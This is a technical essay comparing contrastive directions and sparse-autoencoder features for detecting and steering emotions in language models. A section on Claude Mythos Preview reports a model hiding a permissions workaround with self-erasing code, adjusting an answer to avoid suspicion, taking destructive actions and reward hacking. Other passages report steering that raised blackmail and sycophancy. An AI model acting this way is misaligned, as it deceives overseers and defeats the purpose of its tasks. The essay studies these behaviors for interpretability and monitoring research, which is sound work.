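A widowhood feature that is on for 15% of grief texts and never for other texts has an AUROC of only 0.575, because it misses the other 85% of grief texts. If several such features together cover every kind of grief, their sum could reach an AUROC of 1. A low score for the best single feature may therefore reflect how the dictionary divides up grief, and be poor evidence of whether the dictionary can detect it.

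*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* found strong individual features for fear and many weak ones for disgust. This suggests that a single feature would come closest to the contrastive direction's performance for fear and would do worst for disgust. But the study measured effects on the model's answer, and a feature with a large effect isn't necessarily a good detector.

The result about changed contexts seems the most likely to apply to emotions. If one feature activates for a living room only in English text, another may well activate for grief only in stories about death. A contrastive direction averages over all the contexts in its training texts, so it should depend less on any one of them. But dense detectors can also fail in new contexts, as Sofroniew and colleagues' classifier for unexpressed emotions did on natural documents.

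I would expect the general ranking to hold for emotions too, with a direction slightly ahead of a well-chosen feature.

The size of the gap is harder to guess because an emotion often shows in the tone of a whole passage, while many *AxBench* concepts concern particular words.

### The Mythos Preview episodes

Anthropic had both tools available when it studied misbehavior in Claude Mythos Preview, but it didn't report both for every kind of episode. Peiris lists what the system card covers:

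| Episodes | Emotion directions | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions during a task | reported | reported |
| Hiding a workaround for missing permissions | not reported | reported |
| Making an answer look less suspicious | not reported | reported |
| Failing at a task, then reward hacking | reported | not reported |

Reward hacking means getting credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. In these episodes, the "desperate" reading rose while the model was failing and dropped once it found a shortcut. One task was to prove something unprovable. The reading rose during genuine attempts, fell when the model settled on a trivial solution, and rose briefly when the model doubted it would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

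In the concealment episodes, the model wrote code that erased itself after getting around a permissions limit, and widened a confidence interval so that its answer wouldn't look suspicious. The active features concerned concealment, strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and rationalizing theft. It is unknown whether any emotion reading changed.

Under the functional-emotion interpretation, the model has internal representations that play some of the roles emotions play in people. A representation of desperation, for example, would become active when the model runs out of options and would make extreme measures more likely, so a developer could monitor it as a warning sign.

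Peiris argues that the emotion directions may instead capture only part of a richer representation of the model's situation, including how few options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction computed from stories about desperation would partly pick up "few options left". That direction would predict behavior as long as the situation and the emotion occurred together, but it would miss any part of the situation that has no emotional counterpart.

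Peiris's main evidence is that the emotional readings don't follow a simple pattern. Positive emotions accompany destructive actions, a negative one precedes reward hacking, and the model's "satisfied" reading rises for a wrong proof. All three cases make sense if the readings track situations, since the model was acting decisively in the first, running out of options in the second, and presenting finished work in the third. Peiris also cites steering results, which the next section covers.

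This evidence seems weaker to me than Peiris suggests.

People also take reckless risks when elated, cheat when desperate, and often feel satisfied with wrong proofs. Peiris objects that the functional-emotion view is hard to falsify if it allows a different emotion for each kind of misbehavior. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to the situational view, since one can nearly always look back and find a description of the situation that fits the behavior.

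### The proposed joint test

Peiris proposes applying each tool to the episodes where Anthropic reported only the other. If the emotion readings stay flat during concealment while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion directions do not capture something relevant to safety. In the reward-hacking episodes, if features related to hacking become active before "desperate" rises, or at the same time, Peiris would treat desperation as a correlate of the situation and not the cause of the hack.

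The two kinds of readings are not independent, which limits what their timing can show. Writing an activation as its reconstruction plus an error $\varepsilon$ gives

$$h \cdot v_e = b \cdot v_e + \sum_i f_i(h)\,(d_i \cdot v_e) + \varepsilon \cdot v_e$$

The "desperate" reading is therefore a weighted sum of feature activations, plus a constant and an error. Turning on a hacking feature that points partly along the "desperate" direction raises the reading at the same token simply because the feature is part of that sum, while a feature perpendicular to the direction can be strongly active without affecting the reading. Only a feature that rises several tokens before the reading does would be much evidence about the order of events, and even that wouldn't establish a cause.

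Flat emotion readings during concealment would matter a great deal in practice, because a monitor based on them would miss the behavior. They wouldn't refute the idea that desperation contributes to reward hacking, because that idea doesn't require all misbehavior to be emotional. Clear emotion readings wouldn't decide between the emotional and situational views. Peiris would count them in favor of the emotional view, but the situational view also predicts them wherever situations and emotions occur together.

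A missing dictionary feature would be weaker evidence than a flat reading because, according to Anthropic's card, the dictionary may be too small to include it.

Varying the situation and the emotion separately would be a more decisive test. Some tasks could leave an agent calm but out of options, while others could leave it desperate about a trivial setback with plenty of options. The situational view gains support if the agent takes shortcuts when it lacks options, whatever the "desperate" reading is, and the functional-emotion view gains support if shortcuts follow the reading instead.

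### A fair prediction test

A direct comparison on emotions would be cheap to run on Gemma 2 9B, which has public dictionaries and published emotion directions. For each emotion, every method should get the same labeled texts, perhaps 100 with the emotion and 100 without. The researcher would use them to build three detectors:

- a contrastive direction, both raw and cleaned
- the single feature that best separates the two groups
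- a weighted sum of the 16 features that differ most between them

The weighted sum has an advantage over the direction because its weights are fitted to the labels. A linear classifier on the raw activations, fitted to the same labels, would show how much of any difference is due to fitting. The comparison should also include word counts, since they did so well in *AxBench*.

All the detectors should read the same layer and combine tokens in the same way. The test texts should come from topics and writers absent from the training texts, and some should be in another language. The researcher should fix the settings beforehand, then report one AUROC per emotion for each method. AUROC is suitable because it doesn't depend on how common the emotion is in the test set. For a monitor of a rare emotion, the researcher should also report how many of its alarms are false.

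Testing how well the detectors predict a reply's tone requires people or a separate model to rate that tone without seeing the detectors' readings. The detectors would use only the last token before the reply. At least half of the prompts should call for a tone that differs from the user's mood, or a detector could succeed by tracking that mood instead. To test predictions of choices, the researcher should pick the emotion using one set of activities and test it on another, and compare activities within a category so that differences between categories, such as fraud versus kindness, don't decide the result.

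If the 16 features predicted behaviour as well as the direction on familiar topics but worse on new ones, the dictionary would probably have split the emotion by context, with some features for contexts the labeled texts didn't cover. Adding those features should close the gap. If it didn't, the missing information would most likely be in the reconstruction error.

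## Which representation controls emotional behaviour better?

In the most direct comparison on emotions, which used text, rescaling dictionary features improved emotion recognition more than adding contrastive directions did, with less harm to the model's other predictions. But the directions did slightly better on an outside dataset, and a study of synthetic speech found almost no difference between the methods. The text comparison also used a different type of intervention for each representation, so the representations alone may not explain its results.

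### Adding and rescaling

Adding a contrastive direction moves every activation by the same vector, $\alpha v_e$. Rescaling instead multiplies the activation of each feature in a chosen set $K$ by a number $s_i$:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in K} (s_i - 1)\, f_i(h)\, d_i$$

When a sparse-autoencoder feature is rescaled, the size of the change depends on the text. If a widowhood feature has a decoder direction of length 1 and an activation of 5, a multiplier of 2 moves the residual stream by 5. Where the feature is inactive, no multiplier has any effect. Rescaling can therefore strengthen grief that is already in a text, but it can't introduce grief into a neutral text such as a weather report. Adding a direction can, but it also alters the residual stream at tokens unrelated to emotion.

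Either kind of push works with either representation. A researcher can add a fixed amount of several decoder directions to every activation. Likewise, if $r$ is the reading along a contrastive direction and $r_0$ is its average on neutral text, the researcher can rescale the emotion by changing the activation to

$$h' = h + (s-1)(r - r_0)\,\frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert}$$

at tokens where $r$ is above $r_0$. A study that adds directions and rescales features can't tell us whether the representation or the type of push made the difference. Testing all four combinations would.

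### Matching the strength

The simplest way to match two interventions is to make them move the activations equally far. Sofroniew and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream at that layer. If this length is $R$, a push of strength $\rho$ along $v_e$ needs

$$\alpha = \frac{\rho R}{\lVert v_e \rVert}$$

With $R = 100$, $\rho = 0.05$ and a direction of length 2, $\alpha$ is 2.5.

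A group of features needs the same correction, because the length of a sum depends on the angles between its parts. Six perpendicular decoder directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$. If each pair has a cosine of 0.5, the length is $\sqrt{21} \approx 4.6$, so the same $\alpha$ produces a change almost twice as large. When rescaling features, the researcher can measure the average length of the change over the test tokens and adjust the multipliers until it matches that of the contrastive direction.

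Equal length isn't enough, because the model may be more sensitive to some directions than to others. It's better to test several strengths and measure the damage to the model's text alongside the emotion. These invented results show why:

| Length of the push, relative to the activation | Direction: grief rating | Direction: loss of fluency | Features: grief rating | Features: loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
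| 5% | 2 | 1% | 3 | 2% |
| 10% | 4 | 4% | 5 | 12% |
| 20% | 7 | 12% | 6 | 40% |

At a push of 10%, the features produce more grief than the direction does. But for a user who can accept a 12% loss of fluency, the direction produces a grief rating of 7, while the features produce only 5. Testing only the 10% push would therefore lead this user to choose the wrong method.

Steering effects can also reverse at higher strengths. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward "angry" in a blackmail test, the blackmail rate rose and then fell with increasing strength, apparently because extreme anger disrupted the model's planning.

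A common measure of damage is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between on ordinary text. Higher perplexity is worse. It doesn't measure whether the steered model's own writing is fluent, so a study of emotional writing should also have people or another model rate its fluency. The study should include random directions and random features with the same push length as controls.

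### Emotion recognition in seven models

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* compares the two methods on choosing one of six emotion words for a text. For each emotion, the contrastive direction is the mean activation on that emotion's texts minus the mean on texts about the other five. The contrastive method learns one strength per emotion and uses a layer chosen on a validation set. The feature method learns one multiplier for each emotion feature selected by the earlier ablations. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged.

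The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six emotions. The F1 for fear, for example, combines the share of the model's "fear" answers that are right with the share of fear texts that it labels "fear". Neither method was trained on the EmoEvent dataset. Each cell gives the result without steering, with directions, and with rescaled features.

| Model | Main dataset, macro-F1 | EmoEvent, macro-F1 | Perplexity |
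|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 / 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.49 / 0.49 | 17.54 / 17.80 / 17.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.40 / 0.49 / 0.46 | 13.27 / 13.66 / 13.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.58 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.40 / 0.37 | 14.77 / 19.48 / 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.58 / 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.50 / 0.48 | 34.26 / 61.48 / 32.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.51 | 11.19 / 16.52 / 11.15 |
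| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 / 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.55 / 0.51 | 18.38 / 21.86 / 18.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.46 / 0.42 | 11.51 / 11.52 / 11.53 |
| **Mean** | **0.60 / 0.66 / 0.70** | **0.41 / 0.48 / 0.46** | **17.3 / 23.2 / 17.1** |

On the main dataset, features scored higher than directions in all seven models. If neither method were better, this would happen by chance about once in 128 tries, but six of the models are versions of Gemma, so they aren't independent tests. Surprise accounts for about half of the average gap, with a mean F1 of 0.32 without steering, 0.35 with directions and 0.47 with features. Disgust accounts for another quarter, and the methods were nearly equal for fear and sadness.

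On EmoEvent, the directions beat the features in five models, tied in one and lost in one, which could easily be chance. On XED, a second outside dataset, the features led in at least three of the models, including Gemma 2 9B by 0.52 to 0.50. The features' advantage on the main dataset is fairly clear, but it's uncertain whether it carries over to new data.

The feature method also had far more parameters to tune. It used an average of 251 multipliers across the 11 combinations of model and dictionary in the study, and about 168 across the seven used here. The direction method had six strengths and a choice of layer. Both methods were fitted to 400 labeled training texts per emotion, and the extra multipliers may have let the feature method adapt more closely to the main dataset. A fairer comparison would use a direction for every emotion at every layer. Across Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, that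 would give 156 strengths, compared with 121 feature multipliers.

Rescaling also had an advantage on perplexity, which Shu and colleagues measured on Wikipedia text. Emotion features are probably inactive on most of that text, so multiplying them would have little effect, whereas a direction added at every token disturbs a Wikipedia article as much as a sad story. This doesn't explain why perplexity rose sharply only in the Gemma 3 models, though the strengths learned in training may have been larger there.

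After Shu and colleagues removed texts with words that gave away the label and balanced the emotions, feature steering still raised the average macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.65. With three differently worded prompts, steering improved the score in six models but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. Steering barely changed scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

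Prompting is another useful baseline. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the main score to 0.66, the same as with the directions, but didn't improve the average on either outside dataset.

All of these results concern recognizing emotion, not expressing it.

### Turning up one emotion

Before training the multipliers, Shu and colleagues tried a simpler intervention, multiplying all of an emotion's features at one late layer by the same number, from 1.2 to 16. This worked well for disgust. At layer 34 of Gemma 2 9B, a multiplier of 8 raised the F1 for disgust from 0.44 to 0.69, and the average F1 for the other emotions rose from 0.63 to 0.68. Better disgust answers presumably also meant that fewer disgust texts were mislabeled as anger.

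At layer 37 of the same model, the same multiplier lowered the F1 for surprise from 0.34 to 0.14 and the average F1 for the other emotions from 0.63 to 0.32. Surprise features are often weakly active on texts about other emotions. Suppose that, on a joyful text, joy features contribute 5 to the score for "joy" and surprise features contribute 1 to the score for "surprise". Multiplying the surprise features by 8 raises their contribution to 8, and the model wrongly answers "surprise". The trained multipliers did improve results for surprise, probably because training could set each one separately and adjust the other emotions at the same time.

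The effect of a multiplier also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a multiplier of 8 raised the F1 for disgust from 0.49 to 0.62 at layer 27 but lowered it to 0.29 at layer 30, where a multiplier of 2 raised it slightly, to 0.51. A researcher who tried only the multiplier of 8 at layer 30 would have wrongly concluded that the features don't work.

### Emotion in synthetic speech

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* compares the representations more directly, because it adds a fixed vector in both cases. It uses IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech model. For each emotion, the study adds up the decoder directions of six selected features with equal weights. It compares this vector with the mean difference between emotional and neutral speech, and with the sum of six random features. Twenty people rated the speech from 0 to 5 without knowing which method had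 produced it.

| Method | How well the speech expressed the emotion | How natural it sounded |
|---|---|---|
| Six selected features | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Mean difference | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six random features | 1.82 | 3.22 |

Both methods clearly beat random features. The gap between them is small (0.12), and the study reports no confidence intervals for it, so it's best to treat the methods as tied.

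The two methods also got very similar automatic scores, which measure how closely the speech resembles recordings of the target emotion. The selected features scored 0.912 for anger, 0.885 for happiness and 0.880 for sadness, and the mean difference scored 0.910, 0.879 and 0.876. But random features scored 0.892 for anger even though they did badly with human listeners, so the automatic score is evidently a weak test of whether speech sounds emotional.

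How the researchers chose the features mattered much more than whether they used features or a direction. Selecting features by how strongly they were active, instead of by how many emotional sentences they were active in, lowered the score for anger from 0.912 to 0.822, below the score for random features.

The selected features had a clearer advantage under strong steering. A speech recognizer got 0.57% of the words wrong with the selected features and 2.86% with the mean difference. However, the study doesn't report whether the two vectors had the same length. If the mean difference was longer, it changed the model's activations more at the same nominal strength, which could explain the higher error rate. This is less of a concern when comparing selected and random features, because both vectors are sums of six decoder directions of length 1.

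When the researchers tried to remove an emotion from emotional speech, the features again scored slightly higher than the mean difference for all three emotions. For anger, the similarity to neutral speech was 0.939 with the features and 0.915 with the mean difference.

### Effects on choices, misconduct and reasoning

Other studies steer with only one of the representations, so they can't show which is better. They found that steering with emotion directions or features affects much more than tone.

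Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion directions change Claude's preferences as well as predict them. They split their 64 activities into two halves, steered at a strength of 0.5 on the words describing the activities in one half, and had Claude choose between pairs of activities again. Steering toward "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering toward "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303.

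On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against some alternative would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". These are large shifts, but the original scores ran from 583 to 2465, so an extra 212 points would still leave an activity such as fraud unlikely to be chosen. Across the 35 emotions tested, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's readings had predicted preferences. Part of the effect may come from changing what the activity seems to be, for example from formatting spreadsheets to spending a blissful afternoon formatting them.

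In tests of misconduct, Sofroniew and colleagues used much weaker steering, mostly at strengths up to 0.1. Steering toward "desperate" made both blackmail and reward hacking much more common, while steering toward "calm" made them rarer. In some of the steered transcripts, the model cheated without any visible signs of desperation, so a study that rated only the emotional tone of the text would have missed this effect.

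Pleasantness alone doesn't explain these results, because steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Peiris's situational view also fits the results, since adding a representation of having few options left could make the model cheat too. Steering toward a pleasant emotion ("happy", "loving" or "calm") made Claude more likely to agree with users' false claims.

The clearest evidence that dictionary features can change behavior beyond tone comes from E-STEER, the method that Sun and colleagues used on Qwen3-8B. They steered with separate groups of features for valence, arousal and dominance, and scaled each push to the length of the activation at that token:

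$$\tilde d = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\max}}$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction built from the features, $\delta$ is the chosen level of the emotion, and $\delta_{\max}$ is its highest level. Another constant sets the overall strength. This scaling keeps the same setting from being too weak on one task and ruining the text on another.

Moderate levels usually worked best. On logic, coding and mathematics problems, mild arousal improved the success rate by 4.7% over the neutral setting, but extreme levels lowered it. When the model planned and carried out tasks in several steps as an agent, mildly high dominance improved the overall success rate by 28%. In a safety test, lower valence reduced harmful, biased or false answers by 53%.

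To check that the choice of features mattered, Sun and colleagues repeated a logic test with random features. They measured variation in the success rate across emotion levels as the highest rate minus the lowest, divided by the average. For valence, this variation fell from 34.1% with the selected features to 3.4% with random ones. Averaged over all three dimensions, the reduction was 71%. The main experiments don't include a contrastive direction, so we don't know whether a valence direction would have produced the same curves.

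### Why AxBench and its critics disagree

Most of the wider evidence on steering comes from concepts other than emotion. In 2025, *AxBench* concluded that simple baselines steer better than sparse autoencoders. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that sparse-autoencoder features can do much better if researchers choose and tune them well.

Both use the same scoring. A language model gives each steered text a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

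$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/t + 1/q}$$

where $c$, $t$ and $q$ are the scores for concept, instruction and fluency. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

The strength of the push is therefore very important. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, *AxBench* used one strength for all dictionary features. Suppose one feature works best at a strength of 150 and another at 450. At a shared strength of 300, the first might produce incoherent text and the second might produce text that never mentions its concept. Both would score zero, though each works at its own best strength. Jørgensen and Hansen instead tried strengths from 100 to 575 for each feature, chose the best using some responses, and scored it on others.

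They also replaced the automatic feature descriptions with labels from human-tagged posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With these changes, features in Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, but prompting the model to include the concept still worked better. Random features with the old descriptions scored about as low as in *AxBench*, so the improvement probably came from the changes and not from a difference in setup.

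The concepts also changed, and the new ones may have been easier. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, perhaps because "baseball" is clearer than a convoluted automatic description. The LoRA score came from *AxBench*, which used the original concepts, so we can't tell how LoRA or a contrastive direction would have done on the new ones.

The bigger problem for emotions is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 pairs of features and labels that matched best. This shows that some features steer well toward the topics they represent, but someone who wants to steer toward grief may find no single feature in the dictionary that matches it. The reply is good evidence that poor descriptions and badly set strengths made features look worse than they are, but much weaker evidence that features would beat directions for a given emotion.

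### Filtering a direction through a dictionary

A researcher doesn't have to choose one representation. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a dictionary to remove noise from a contrastive direction. They encode every text, keep the $k$ features whose average activations differ most between the two sets of texts, and set the rest to zero. They then rebuild the activations, add back the reconstruction error, and take the difference of means. In the notation used earlier for breaking up a direction, the result is

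$$v_{\text{filtered}} = \sum_{i \in K} \Delta f_i\, d_i + \Delta\varepsilon$$

where $K$ is the set of kept features. The filter therefore drops the features with small differences, which are more likely to reflect chance variation between the texts.

It doesn't remove large differences unrelated to the emotion, such as a hospital setting shared by the grief texts. Someone still has to read the features and remove the unrelated ones.

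Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on six behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy and refusal, but no emotions. With 1,000 of 131,072 features kept, the filtered direction did better than the original on five of the six behaviors. With 5,000 kept, it did better on only three. Each behavior had just 50 test prompts, and the differences at 1,000 features were one to four prompts. The results are encouraging but could be mostly luck, especially if the number of features is chosen after seeing the scores.

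Sentiment is the closest this kind of test has come to emotion. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares a plain contrastive direction with vectors built from dictionary features chosen in several ways. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by a fluency score based on short sequences of words, where higher is better.

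| Steering vector | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2, fluency 4.43 | 38.5, fluency 4.65 |
| Contrastive direction | 45.0, fluency 4.37 | 42.5, fluency 4.52 |
| Features with the largest difference in average activation | 59.7, fluency 3.98 | 46.9, fluency 4.44 |
| Features that differ in both strength and frequency | 45.1, fluency 4.21 | 50.0, fluency 4.51 |
| Features that share the most information with the behavior | 65.6, fluency 4.26 | 44.4, fluency 4.45 |

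In Llama, features chosen by their average activation improved the success rate by 15 points over the direction but noticeably reduced fluency, so stronger steering may explain some of the gain. The Gemma result is more convincing because features that differ in both strength and frequency beat the direction by 7 points at almost the same fluency.

Of the four rules tested for selecting features, choosing those that share the most information with the behaviour worked best in Llama and worst in Gemma. The rule based on both strength and frequency had the opposite result. A researcher would need separate validation data to choose a rule. Features also don't always work better than the plain direction, which beat all four rules in Gemma on a task about conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge.

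Adding more features didn't reliably help either, as performance usually leveled off or declined between 100 and 1,500 features. Liu and colleagues suspected that feature splitting leaves some useful features low in the ranking, so they added features with decoder directions similar to those of the top-ranked ones. This raised the success rate of the rule based on average activation from 59.7% to 62.7% in Llama and from 46.9% to 47.5% in Gemma. An emotion like disgust, which is spread over many weak features, might benefit more from this than fear would.

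### A worked choice for two users

Suppose a game studio wants a character in a Gemma 2 9B story to sound furious in every scene, even ones about breakfast. The studio should try a prompt first, since prompting did best in the *AxBench* comparisons. If the anger fades over long scenes, a contrastive direction is the natural next step. It averages over many contexts, and adding it works even in scenes with no anger to amplify, where rescaling anger features would do little.

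The studio could compute a cleaned anger direction and test it at strengths of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the average activation length. Readers would rate the anger and fluency of perhaps 50 scenes at each strength, without knowing how the model was steered. The studio would then use the highest strength that keeps the writing acceptable. A filtered version of the direction is worth testing at the same strengths. Combining several anger features might also work, but it would take more tuning, and Presa and de Oliveira found that such combinations often made Gemma's text incoherent.

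Suppose a company uses Gemma 2 2B to sort complaints by emotion. The model correctly labels disgust at spoiled food but labels disgust at a manager's cruelty as anger. Adding a general disgust direction could push angry and even neutral complaints toward the "disgust" label. Rescaling sparse-autoencoder features seems more suitable because it mostly affects texts where those features are already active.

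The company would collect complaints about cruelty, spoiled food and ordinary annoyances, then look for features that are much more active on the cruelty complaints than on the others. It could multiply those features by 2, 4 and 8 at a late layer and check that the cruelty labels improve while the other labels stay the same. This may work, since when Shu and colleagues multiplied all the disgust features at layer 24 of this model by 8, the F1 for disgust rose from 0.29 to 0.62 and the average F1 for the other emotions rose from 0.56 to 0.60.

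But they boosted disgust as a whole, and nobody has shown that boosting the features for one kind of disgust leaves the other unchanged. Disgust and anger also share features in this model, so some of the best candidates may raise both scores. The company should also test a narrow contrastive direction, computed from complaints about cruelty minus those about ordinary annoyances, and rescale the reading along it. If that works as well as boosting the features at the same fluency, the company doesn't need the dictionary.
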